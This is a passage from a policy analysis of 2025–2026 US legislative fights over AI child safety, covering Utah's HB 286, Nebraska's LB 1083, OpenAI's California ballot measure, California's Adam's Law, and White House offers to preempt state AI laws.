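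The child-safety half of the Utah bill had a much lower reporting threshold than the RAISE Act, since harm to a single child would have triggered a report. But it did not forbid any particular chatbot behaviour. Companies would have chosen their own safeguards and faced a penalty for breaking their promises, so a vague plan would have been easier to keep than a strict one. Fiefia told legislators that he had already removed a mandatory outside audit and the creation of safety standards from the bill (Route Fifty's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (2026)).

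The revenue and computing thresholds also applied to both halves. The bill would have reached OpenAI but probably not Character Technologies.

Fiefia's second bill, HB 438, dealt directly with chatbots' behaviour. It prohibited responses that encourage suicide, self-harm or crime, required referrals to crisis services and restricted the use of minors' data. "Both bills really come from the same place", he told the Deseret News (2026), meaning that AI was already shaping children's lives and the rules had not caught up.

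### The campaign in Utah

Encode and the Secure AI Project openly promoted HB 286 from the start. Both supplied quotations for the launch announcement, published by Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project spoke of "major risks from AI", while Adam Billen of Encode spoke of families and social media. National groups that had worked with Fiefia on the bill put him in touch with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who testified for it on 27 January (Deseret News, 2026). Route Fifty reports that most members of the public who spoke at the hearing, including parents, supported the bill. The committee approved it 8–0, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

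On the House floor, Fiefia told the story of "Adam", a teenager who died after using a chatbot that its maker had rushed out ahead of a competitor without following its own safety rules. The details match the Raines' case against OpenAI, though no court has yet tested the allegations. The story suited HB 286 better than most chatbot stories would have, because the bill would have required a company to publish its child-safety assessment before release and to follow its own plan.

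The backers relied heavily on a poll. The launch announcement reported that 90% of Utah voters, 76% of them strongly, favoured making developers adopt protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children", and that 71% worried more about Utah regulating AI too little than too much. Because the question about protocols combined critical risks with protecting children, it cannot show which of the two people cared about, and few respondents would oppose protecting children. The announcement called the poll "a recent statewide survey" but did not say in its text who had paid for it. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reports that Encode paid for it, with help from the Secure AI Project.

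A fuller poll that January, by the firm Public Opinion Strategies, found more than 90% support for every component of the bill, according to the Deseret News (2026). The newspaper also describes a survey by the Sutherland Institute, a Utah think tank, in which 80% of voters said that monitoring a child's use of AI was primarily the parents' job, and only 3% said it was the state's. In the same survey, 87% wanted some or heavy regulation of AI businesses. The two surveys do not contradict each other, because people can believe both that parents should supervise their children and that companies should make safer products.

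### The White House memo

In a one-sentence memo on 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs told Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, that the administration was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" (White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026)). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed the memo and reported that White House officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. According to an Axios source, the officials offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

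President Trump's December executive order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety. An opinion article in the Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of going back on a compromise with Republican states. But half of HB 286 concerned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which the exception did not cover. White House officials could have asked Fiefia to remove that half and keep the child protection plan. According to Axios, they did not, which makes it harder to believe that they objected only to the frontier-model rules.

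Jennie DeSerio, who grew up in Utah, then organised a letter to the state's leaders. Her 16-year-old son, Mason, died by suicide in 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about suicide. The Deseret News counts nine signatories and Mitchell (2026), in *'Social Media Murdered My Son'*, counts ten. All were parents whose children had died or been harmed, and they blamed causes including drug sales, sextortion, social media algorithms and chatbots. HB 286 would not have applied to most of these, but the parents wrote that social media companies had never had to disclose what they knew about risks to children, and that AI companies were trying to avoid having to do so. They attacked Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, by name and said of the bill that officials unwilling to meet bereaved families "have not earned the authority to kill it".

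Governor Spencer Cox also said that states should take the lead (KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026)). The legislature's leaders did not follow him. House Speaker Mike Schultz said the bill "went well beyond protecting kids". Cullimore thought Utah should regulate particular uses of AI, not the underlying technology.

HB 286 never reached the Senate, although some reports say it died there. The legislative tracker PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) records that the House postponed its vote on 5 February, a week before the memo, then sent the bill back to the Rules Committee on 3 March and dropped it on 6 March. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) wrongly places the memo before the postponement. The White House may still have caused the delay, since its talks with Fiefia began around the start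 of February. The memo made the House much less likely to return to the bill, but the bill was already in trouble.

HB 438, the chatbot bill, passed the House by 68 votes to 1 and had the backing of legislative leaders, but the Senate rejected it on 5 March by 15 votes to 12 (PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026)). Because HB 438 also failed, despite containing no frontier-model rules, the child protection plan in HB 286 might have failed even as a separate bill.

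### Nebraska's LB 1083

Nebraska legislators considered a similar bill, LB 1083, that winter. Like HB 286, it required a plan for both public safety and child protection, but it applied to more companies. It covered frontier developers and "large chatbot providers" with at least 10 million monthly users in the United States, according to the Nebraska Legislature's committee statement. It could therefore have covered a popular companion app whose maker had not trained a frontier model. The sponsor described the bill as covering "the most widely used chatbots and the most advanced" systems (Nebraska Legislature's *Introducer's Statement of Intent*).

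Encode and the Secure AI Project hired the same law firm to lobby for Nebraska's LB 1083 and together spent nearly $50,000 between January and mid-March, according to public records cited in the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). A committee heard the bill on 9 February, the same day as LB 1185, a narrower bill on chatbots and mental health (Nebraska Legislature (2026)). LB 1083 reached the full legislature's agenda in March, but legislators postponed it indefinitely on 17 April (LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026)).

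Americans for Responsible Innovation joined the dispute but led neither campaign. It criticised the White House memo, and its summary of HB 286 listed child safety plans, whistleblowers and cybersecurity threats but left out biological weapons and loss of control (Americans for Responsible Innovation). In March it published a letter from state lawmakers objecting to federal attempts to halt their AI bills (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)). The published accounts of the Utah and Nebraska campaigns do not mention Common Sense Media, Fairplay, the Center for Humane Technology, the Tech Justice Law Project, EPIC or AI Now, and they mention the Future of Life Institute only as a funder of Encode. Tech Oversight co-signed a coalition letter for the RAISE Act in November 2025, and some of these groups may have signed it too.

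### The charge of smuggling

*The AI Safety Racket*, an article in the right-wing newsletter Dossier, makes the most detailed case against the Utah campaign. The bill's definitions use the computing power that goes into a model and the revenue of its maker. The article argues that these are thresholds for a law on catastrophic risk and do not determine whether a chatbot is safe for a child. It adds that California had just passed such a law, which a Republican legislature would be unlikely to copy under its own name.

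On this account, the bill's backers added a child protection plan and made it the focus of their public campaign. They found a Republican sponsor, hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican Speaker of the Utah House, as a lobbyist, commissioned favourable polls and brought in parents to testify. They then presented opposition to the bill as an attack on children. Republicans who thought they were voting for child safety would have enacted California's frontier-model law without learning that the organisations behind it had ties to effective altruism. The article also links the Utah campaign to Humans First, a national group that it accuses of using the same method.

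Much of the factual detail is correct. Encode gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 on 14 January, the bill became public on 19 January, and Curtis did lobby for the Secure AI Project. But work on the bill was probably well advanced when Encode made its donation, since Doris of the Secure AI Project had registered as a lobbyist in Utah the previous October and national groups had helped develop the text. The dates therefore do not show that the money bought the bill. It looks more like support for an ally who was about to run for higher office. The donation still gave people a fair reason to ask questions, and the launch announcement, in which Encode praised Fiefia, did not mention it.

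The claim that HB 286 copied SB 53 "almost word-for-word" is nearly true of the bill's public safety provisions, which set the same threshold for a catastrophe. But the requirements for a child protection plan and for reports of harm to individual children were new. Fiefia said no other state required such a plan. The newsletter's term for the child-safety framing, "window dressing", does not describe the bill's legal effect, because a company that broke its child protection plan would have faced the same fines as one that broke its public safety plan.

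The article is weakest on Encode's funding. It traces the money through the Future of Life Institute to a network around Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. The institute does fund Encode, but the institute's largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, not Moskovitz. The Washington Examiner found other sources in Encode's tax documents for 2024, including $125,000 from Hopelab, part of the philanthropic network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation. A Utah Republican might well want to know about these liberal donors, but their grants are not hidden effective altruist funding.

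The case against the Secure AI Project is stronger. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and the Secure AI Project does not publish its donors. Beckstead's past job does not prove that the foundation funds his current work, so the newsletter has not shown that Moskovitz funded the Utah campaign. But the Secure AI Project could settle the question by publishing a list of its donors, and it is badly placed to refuse because it wants AI companies to be more transparent.

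There is also evidence for the critics' view in Tennessee. The Washington Examiner reports that Encode and the Secure AI Project, which are based in Washington and San Francisco, run a group in the state called Tennesseans for AI Safety. Whether that is astroturf depends on how plainly the group tells Tennesseans who runs it, but the name suggests a local movement.

### How the backers answered

Fiefia did not respond to the Washington Examiner's questions about Encode's donation. Part of his account of his motives predates The Dossier's article, and the account has been consistent. He told the Deseret News in January that he wanted to protect children. In April he told the AP (*Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI*, 2026) that his time at Google had convinced him that large technology companies put money ahead of "doing right for the human race". He also thought defending states'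 rights mattered most when a fellow Republican was in the White House.

Billen said that Encode had worked in Utah with "survivor parents on both sides of the aisle" and cooperated with anyone who shared its goals. He pointed out that Encode had supported the Trump administration and Senator Ted Cruz on the Take It Down Act. Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, cited 91% support for HB 286 among both Republicans and Democrats. A spokesman later added that elected officials often approached the group for help. None of these replies deals with the Secure AI Project's donors.

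The parents were answering the White House and wrote before The Dossier published its article, but their letter is relevant to the charge that children were only packaging for the rest of the bill. They wanted more than the child protection plan. They supported the bill's overall aim of making companies disclose what they know. DeSerio described this as telling the public "every safety testing result" before a product's release and reporting the harm when something goes wrong. She had been lobbying legislators since 2022, well before anyone drafted HB 286, so it would be odd to describe her as a prop in someone else's campaign, though national groups clearly found her support useful.

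Daniel McCay, a Republican state senator, shared the critics' objection but did not allege a conspiracy. He noted that the bill went beyond child safety to whistleblowers and risk disclosure, and he thought it would have driven AI companies out of Utah. He was right about the contents, but the backers had not hidden them. Anyone could read them in the bill, and even the launch announcement described it as covering risks to both children and public safety. The backers did choose to emphasise child safety, however, and one of them, the Secure AI Project, did not say who was paying. This gave opponents an easy way to discredit the parents along with the lobbyists.

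Fiefia then ran against McCay for the state Senate and made AI a central issue in his campaign. He won the Republican primary on 23 June 2026 by 69.5% to 30.5%, and by late November he was senator-elect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Voters at a campaign meeting that the AP attended also discussed water supplies and immigration. But defying the White House on AI had not stopped Fiefia from winning the nomination, and he told Axios after the primary that he would keep working on the same issues in the Senate.

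## OpenAI's California ballot measure and the 2026 law that followed

In Utah, opponents of HB 286 wanted to know who was paying for a campaign about children's safety. The same question came up in California in early 2026, where OpenAI provided the money. OpenAI and Common Sense Media had proposed a ballot measure on children's use of chatbots. Other advocacy groups thought the measure would mainly protect the company. The partners put it on hold, and the dispute moved to the state legislature, which passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

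### Two ballot measures become one

In California, anyone who collects enough signatures can put a proposed law to the voters. After Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, filed a measure to restore the bill's protections. OpenAI then introduced a rival measure, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described in December as the second initiative of its kind. On 9 January 2026 the two organisations replaced both with a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said that it had written the text and that competing measures would have confused voters.

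Common Sense Media (2024) had already announced a partnership with OpenAI on guidelines and teaching materials. In October 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) still rated ChatGPT "High Risk" and advised teenagers not to use it for mental health advice. But OpenAI's lobbyists had fought AB 1064 only months before the merger, and KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* called the merger a surprise.

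Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that the partnership appealed to the company because voters, lawmakers and parents trusted Common Sense Media. Steyer said polls showed overwhelming support for stronger protections and he would use any route that got them into law.

The table compares the joint measure with the final text of AB 1064.

| | AB 1064 (vetoed) | Parents & Kids Safe AI Act |
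|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | The attorney general, or a child who suffered actual harm (or a parent) | The attorney general; critics said it limited families' ability to sue |
| Harm | Six listed kinds of behaviour, including encouraging self-harm and erotic exchanges | Safeguards against similar content, but critics said the definition of "severe harms" left out emotional distress |
| Later changes | By an ordinary vote of the legislature | By a two-thirds vote of the legislature |
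| Audits | None | Independent audits, with child-safety risks reported to the attorney general |
| Advertising and data | No rules | No advertising aimed at children, and no sale of their data without parental consent |

Common Sense Media had a reasonable case for the compromise. The governor had just vetoed its bill, AB 1064, and he cannot veto a ballot measure. The joint text also restored the independent audits that the legislature had removed from the bill, and it covered chatbots in general, including ChatGPT. If Common Sense Media had run its own measure against one funded by OpenAI, voters could easily have rejected both.

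In February two groups that had worked on earlier AI bills, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight's California branch, sent lawmakers a letter opposing the measure. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* quotes their warning that the measure would exempt AI companies from the "robust framework of laws already established ...". They also thought its narrow definition of harm would shield companies from liability for damage to children's mental health.

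John Bennett, who runs CITED, objected to Common Sense Media negotiating the deal alone with OpenAI and leaving out the advocates who had been lobbying alongside it. He also found the tactics puzzling, because a ballot measure usually starts out very strong, which gives its sponsors something to trade away in the legislature. Common Sense Media did not directly answer the letter's objections but repeated that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country.

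The critics' best argument was that chatbots develop quickly, and legislators would have needed a two-thirds vote to address a newly discovered danger. Padilla, who wrote SB 243, the 2025 companion chatbot law, shared this worry. He told KQED that the measure would put the rules into the state constitution, where they would be hard to revise. The right to sue also mattered because families had brought most of the early chatbot cases, and a public prosecutor may have other priorities or too few staff.

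Common Sense Media met the opposing groups in February, and the measure was then suspended, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Its backers began negotiating with the legislature. But a suspended measure can return, and on 18 March Encode, EPIC and other advocacy groups asked OpenAI to withdraw it completely. EPIC (2026) said the measure was "designed to protect OpenAI, not children" and set a precedent for companies to write the rules that govern them.

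### The coalition and its undisclosed funder

The campaign for the measure had a political committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. In the spring of 2026 the San Francisco Standard reported that people in child-safety groups had supported the coalition without knowing that OpenAI was paying for it. According to Gizmodo's summary of the newspaper's findings, *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, OpenAI was the coalition's only funder, but neither the coalition's messages to advocacy groups nor the marketing on its website mentioned the company. An unnamed non-profit leader told the Standard that the discovery left "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading". OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment.

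Futurism's summary of the same report calls the coalition a front group that lawyers working for OpenAI founded. Another summary, on the blog of the software company Mysterium VPN and so a weaker source, says that emails in February described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". In March the coalition asked some of the same groups to endorse a list of policy priorities, which the Standard considered vague but fairly uncontroversial. At least two groups left after they learned about the money, according to Wikiwand's summary.

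OpenAI disclosed its role to the state. Its *Statement of Members* (2026), a form it signed on 8 January, gives the committee's registered name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Anyone could have found this in the state's campaign records, but a small charity deciding whether to answer an email about children's safety would not normally search them. Even a local television station, NBC Bay Area, got the relationship backwards. It reported that the company was "joining forces with" the coalition, and Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* repeats that report.

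The coalition therefore met at least part of its legal duty to disclose, but acted like an astroturf group towards the people it was recruiting. Those people had particular reason to care who was paying, because OpenAI was defending itself against families whose children had died. Lehane had said openly that OpenAI valued Common Sense Media's credibility. If the February emails did name only Common Sense Media, the coalition used that credibility without letting recipients judge the partnership for themselves.

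Gizmodo also suggests a private motive, because the measure required age assurance and Sam Altman heads a company that sells age verification. There is little evidence for this. The law that passed relies first on age information from phones and app stores, so it does not require chatbot companies to buy age verification.

### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

A few months earlier, in 2025, OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode and several other small groups that opposed its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company, demanding to know who funded them. OpenAI was in a legal battle with Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, and suspected that he or another competitor was behind the opposition.

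Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and whether those funders owned shares in OpenAI's competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that the groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta. One of OpenAI's clues was that the head of another group, CANI, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who owned the house said they named the company after the street's former name.

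According to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025), Encode's Nathan Calvin made the more serious accusation in October 2025 that OpenAI had used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics and weaken SB 53, the frontier-model bill Encode was sponsoring. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also commented publicly, which he said was "possibly a risk to my whole career".

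OpenAI's question was legitimate, because a competitor that secretly paid for a campaign against OpenAI would be deceiving legislators. Encode has a distant link to Musk through one of its funders, the Future of Life Institute, which Musk once helped to fund. But Encode discloses the institute's funding, and the link is not evidence that Musk directed Encode's work. The timing fits Calvin's account but does not prove what OpenAI intended. Whatever the motive, answering a subpoena is a heavy burden for an organisation with three full-time employees.

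O'Leary's name is also on the January form for the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. OpenAI had gone to court to find out who paid for other people's advocacy, and it was now funding this coalition without the recruits' knowledge. This gave Encode a second reason to oppose the measure, besides its contents, so its signature on the March letter is not simply evidence of loyalty to child-protection groups.

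### The move to the legislature

Padilla had introduced SB 1119 on 17 February, before the quarrel became fully public. Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had written AB 1064, promoted a parallel bill and became co-authors of Padilla's. According to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, both bills built on the ballot measure's framework. Common Sense Media can therefore claim some credit for the law, even though the measure never reached the voters.

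The bill passed the Senate unanimously in May, but its text kept changing until the last weekend of the session. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records substantial amendments on 25 June, 17 August and 28 August. Altman reportedly contacted Newsom with concerns before the final votes. On 31 August the Assembly passed the bill by 64 votes to 4, and the Senate accepted the changes by 39 to 0, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

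### What Adam's Law requires

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's broad definition of a companion chatbot, so it covers general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as apps sold as companions. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a company must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. The first source for a user's age is the signal that a 2025 law requires devices and app stores to provide. A company that bars under-18s has to follow only the rules on users' ages and publish how it complies.

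For companies that do admit children, most duties begin on 1 July 2027. The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, requires them to:

- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and publish a child safety policy;
- limit a child to one hour in a single session and two hours a day across all the company's chatbots, and switch off push notifications;
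- keep a crisis protocol that refers children to a helpline; and
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating, engaging in obscene exchanges, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious or human, or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

Only a parent with a linked account can change the time limits. A 17-year-old whose parents never create an account therefore gets two hours a day with ChatGPT, including time spent on homework. But the limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager can switch to a competitor's chatbot when the time runs out. TechNet, a trade group, argued that such limits suit a companion app better than a tool for schoolwork, which is a fair objection to a law with such a broad definition.

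The parental alert is weaker than the announcement suggests. When a company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked, provided this does not put the child in serious danger, or give the child an easy way to connect directly to a crisis line, or do both. The company has to notify a parent, where practicable, only once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

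Some discretion makes sense, because an alert could expose a child to an abusive parent. But the Raines' complaint was that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages and nobody had intervened. A company in the same position could choose the crisis line and still comply with this part of the law named after him. The law's other rules, on emotional reliance and on content that promotes suicide, address the family's allegations more directly.

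The law also requires companies to keep records of conversations that show serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years afterward. Megan Garcia had told the Senate that she was not allowed to read her son's last words. Adam's Law preserves parents' existing right to request a child's data, but it does not create a new right for them to read such conversations.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue for actual damages if a child is harmed because a company broke the rules on crises, safeguards, default settings, notices or harmful content. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional distress must be serious. All other legal duties remain in force, so families can still bring product-liability claims like the Raines'. This addresses the main fear about the ballot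 measure, that it would replace existing protections with weaker ones.

One technical change may leave a temporary gap in protections for children. TechNet had complained that SB 243 and the new bill set overlapping rules, and the final text deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including break reminders and limits on sexual images. The deletion has no delayed start, so it would normally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement rules begin six months later. Unless legislators correct this, children will have fewer specific protections in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026, although the general suicide protocol will continue to apply.

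The law could also face a free-speech challenge, since its rules about flattery and romantic language restrict what a chatbot writes. The Assembly committee's staff cited the Garcia case to argue that the First Amendment does not protect text from an AI "operating on its own", but the ruling in that case left the question open.

### What changed over the summer

Comparing the June text with the signed law shows how much both sides gained and lost in the final negotiations.

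| | 25 June version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Families' lawsuits | For actual harm from any violation, with punitive damages possible | For actual harm from violations of specified rules; punitive damages removed from the list of remedies |
| Parental alerts | To a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm | To a linked parent, or direct access to a crisis line for the child, if there is an imminent threat |
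| Memory of past conversations | Off, with deletion within 48 hours, unless a parent consents | Off by default, but companies can provide it to 16- and 17-year-olds if they have effective safeguards |
| Notifications | Off during certain hours | Off at all times unless a parent changes this |
| Emotional attachment | No "excessively sycophantic" responses | No disproportionate flattery, romantic interest, claims of a special bond or encouragement of emotional reliance |
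| Advertising | No product advertising during chats | Labelled advertising allowed if it is not based on the child's personal information from the chat, with some exceptions |
| Independent audits | Every year | First by 2029, then every two years and before some riskier updates |

Companies gained the most on liability and audits. Those with annual revenue below $500 million do not need an audit until 2032, an exemption that will probably cover many dedicated companion apps. The signed law omits two provisions of the June version, which would have let researchers study anonymised audit data and required the attorney general to publish an annual report. Companies need to publish only a high-level summary of each audit, and the attorney general can ask for the full report only for cause.

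The rules on emotional attachment became clearer and in some ways stricter. Industry groups had objected that nobody could define "sycophantic" precisely, while a teachers' union and the Children's Advocacy Institute wanted the bill to ban simulated intimacy. The final list of forbidden behaviours partly satisfied both.

The change to memory also had an unexpected benefit for families. Deleting conversations within 48 hours would have protected children's privacy, but it could also have destroyed chat logs, which are the main evidence in the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths.

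### Who supported the law and what they conceded

OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 on 28 August, the day the bill was last amended. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) praised the bill's requirements on age, audits, parental controls and crisis support, and welcomed the decision to preserve "responsible uses of memory". It did not list families' right to sue or the daily time limit among the key provisions it supported. It also said later study would offer opportunities to "improve key provisions".

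Even so, OpenAI's position had changed considerably. In 2025 it had opposed AB 1064, and early in 2026 it was promoting a measure that, according to its critics, limited families' lawsuits. It now supported a law that let families sue and that legislators could strengthen by an ordinary vote. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) treats this as a new approach to state regulation. But the law probably required little of OpenAI, which already offered teenagers a version of ChatGPT with parental controls, break reminders and a ban on romantic conversation. To explain the wider change of strategy, Amba Kak of AI Now argues in AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash* that companies that can no longer oppose every rule try to put themselves "in the driver's seat".

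Common Sense Media gave up its ballot measure and AB 1064's strict "not foreseeably capable" test. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures instead. In return, the group got audits, time limits and data rules, none of which were in AB 1064 by the time it reached the governor.

Most of the groups that had opposed the ballot measure preferred a bill, but not all of them endorsed this one. On 1 July the Assembly committee listed CITED, Common Sense Media, Encode, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Children Now among the supporters, though Encode and Children Now wanted a stronger text. The Children's Advocacy Institute and the Parent Collective would support the bill only if it was amended. Tech Oversight and EPIC were not on the list.

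That list predates the August amendments, so it does not show who supported the final version. Adam Raine's parents did support it, thanking the legislature after the last vote and calling the bill "a serious and much needed step forward". The bill's three authors also said they had worked with families and children's advocates throughout. For the advocacy groups, the safest conclusion is that CITED, Common Sense Media and Encode all supported the bill while it still had annual audits and a broader right to sue.

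Fairplay preferred a different model bill. In its *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), its director, Josh Golin, called on OpenAI to stop obstructing state bills that would hold the company accountable, such as the People-First Chatbot Bill, a model text that EPIC had published. The committee's list of supporters and opponents does not include the Future of Life Institute, the Center for Humane Technology, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Secure AI Project, ParentsTogether or the Tech Justice Law Project.

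### The damage to trust

The January deal damaged trust among child-protection groups more than trust between them and the catastrophic-risk groups. CITED and Tech Oversight had reason to feel that Common Sense Media had used leverage from a shared campaign to negotiate alone. Common Sense Media could answer that it had written the original measure and did not have to give anyone a veto. But its partners had also put political effort into AB 1064, and they would have had to live with a law that was difficult to amend.

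The split did not last in its original form. By July, CITED and Common Sense Media were supporting the same bill. This suggests that they could still work together when legislators ran the negotiations, but it doesn't show that either would trust the other to bargain with a company on its behalf. Trust may remain an issue because Common Sense Media lists Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the funders of its new Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products, though it says the institute alone is responsible for its standards and evaluations. Common Sense Media's "High Risk" rating of October 2025 is some evidence that it can criticise a partner, but it came before the joint ballot campaign.

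The groups that left the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition objected more to its hidden funding than to its policies, which were fairly uncontroversial. This matters for catastrophic-risk groups because the Secure AI Project does not publish its donors either, and a children's charity that has discovered one undisclosed funder will be quicker to ask the next organisation who funds it.

Encode came out of the episode in a better position. It opposed a measure promoted by Common Sense Media, its ally against the federal ban on state AI laws, and then both groups supported SB 1119. Encode also asked for a stronger bill, even though the bill had no rules on weapons or loss of control. This is better evidence of interest in children's safety than its late signature for AB 1064. But Encode was already in conflict with OpenAI over the subpoenas, and backing a popular children's bill did not require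 it to concede anything on frontier models.

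## Offers in Washington to trade child protection for federal control of AI law

While California was settling Adam's Law, the Trump administration and Republican leaders in Congress were still trying to stop states from writing any AI rules. After the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025, they needed something to offer in exchange, and they usually chose child protection. Under these proposals, Congress would leave states' child-safety laws alone or pass new federal ones, and states would lose much of their power to regulate AI, including frontier models.

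The offer tested the alliance more than the 2025 ban had, because the ban threatened both camps' laws at once, while the offer gave child-protection groups a reason to leave their partners. Some proposals instead offered catastrophic-risk groups federal rules for frontier AI if they accepted weaker state consumer protection.

| Offer | Children's protection | Frontier-model rules |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | An exception for state child-safety laws, but only in the advice to Congress | State laws exposed to federal lawsuits and funding cuts |
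| White House framework, March 2026 | Federal parental controls and age assurance; only "generally applicable" state laws clearly safe | State laws overridden; federal agencies to build up expertise |
| White House and Blackburn, June 2026 | The Kids Online Safety Act and age verification | Some state AI laws blocked for three years |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | State laws on the use of AI left in place | State laws on AI development replaced for three years by federal plans and audits |
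| Senate draft, September 2026 | Unclear; the reported terms concern catastrophic risks | State laws overridden; a federal power to block unsafe models |

### An exception that shrank

President Trump signed the executive order on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), presents leadership in AI as a matter of "national and economic security and dominance". A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict funding for states with burdensome rules. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the order exempts state laws on child safety, government purchasing and AI infrastructure from preemption.

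The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?* points out that the order's child-safety exception applies only to section 8, in which Trump told officials to draft recommendations for Congress. The administration had therefore promised not to ask Congress to override a state's chatbot law for children, but had not ruled out suing over one.

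The groups that the exception was meant to reassure still opposed the order. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called it "an outrageous betrayal of the states" (*Comment on Executive Order, “Ensuring A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence”*, 2025). PACT, a parents' group, called it "an insult to parents, families, and states" (*Trump’s AI Executive Order Sticks it to Parents, Families, and States*).

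The White House published its recommendations on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to let parents oversee their children's privacy settings, screen time and exposure to content on AI platforms, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. Tools that minors are likely to use would need "commercially reasonable" age assurance, and existing limits on collecting children's data would apply to AI.

But the exception for state laws had become narrower. The White House now asked Congress to spare states' "generally applicable laws protecting children", according to IAPP's *Children's online safety, preemption highlight White House's AI policy recommendations*. California's SB 243 applies only to companion chatbots, so Congress could follow this advice exactly and still override it. Tech Policy Press' *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* makes this argument,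 and nothing in the wording seems to rule out such an override. The 2025 ban had the same weakness because it used the same distinction.

The White House offered catastrophic-risk groups even less. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that national-security agencies have enough technical expertise to understand the most capable models and plan for any dangers, partly by consulting the developers. Better-informed agencies would be useful, but unlike SB 53, this recommendation would not require developers to publish safety plans or report incidents.

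The Foundation for American Innovation argued in *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) that the fight over the 2025 ban had produced a consensus that Congress should not preempt state laws without a national framework, and that the White House had now begun to fill one in. The White House framework did so for child protection, at least in outline.

Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute both refused the trade. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026), Steyer welcomed federal safety measures as a minimum but "fundamentally" disagreed with stopping states from "passing and enforcing AI safety laws". He spoke of risks to families "and other constituencies" and did not ask for a better exception for children. His position also protected state laws on frontier models, although he did not mention those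 models.

The institute's response was almost the reverse. In *Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations* (Jones, 2026), the institute's policy chief, Michael Kleinman, said that AI "ravages families, eliminates jobs, and threatens to replace humans wholesale". Only the last of these is close to the institute's main concern. Kleinman also accused Trump's adviser David Sacks of trying to block "commonsense child safety legislation" in Utah. He apparently meant HB 286, although half of that bill dealt with catastrophic risks.

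Kleinman's refusal was also more conditional than Steyer's. He rejected preemption "without meaningful guardrails", which leaves room for a deal with strong federal rules, whereas Steyer, speaking for the children's group, wanted states to remain free to go further in any case. But one phrase in a press statement is only slight evidence of what the institute would accept.

### The Kids Online Safety Act as payment

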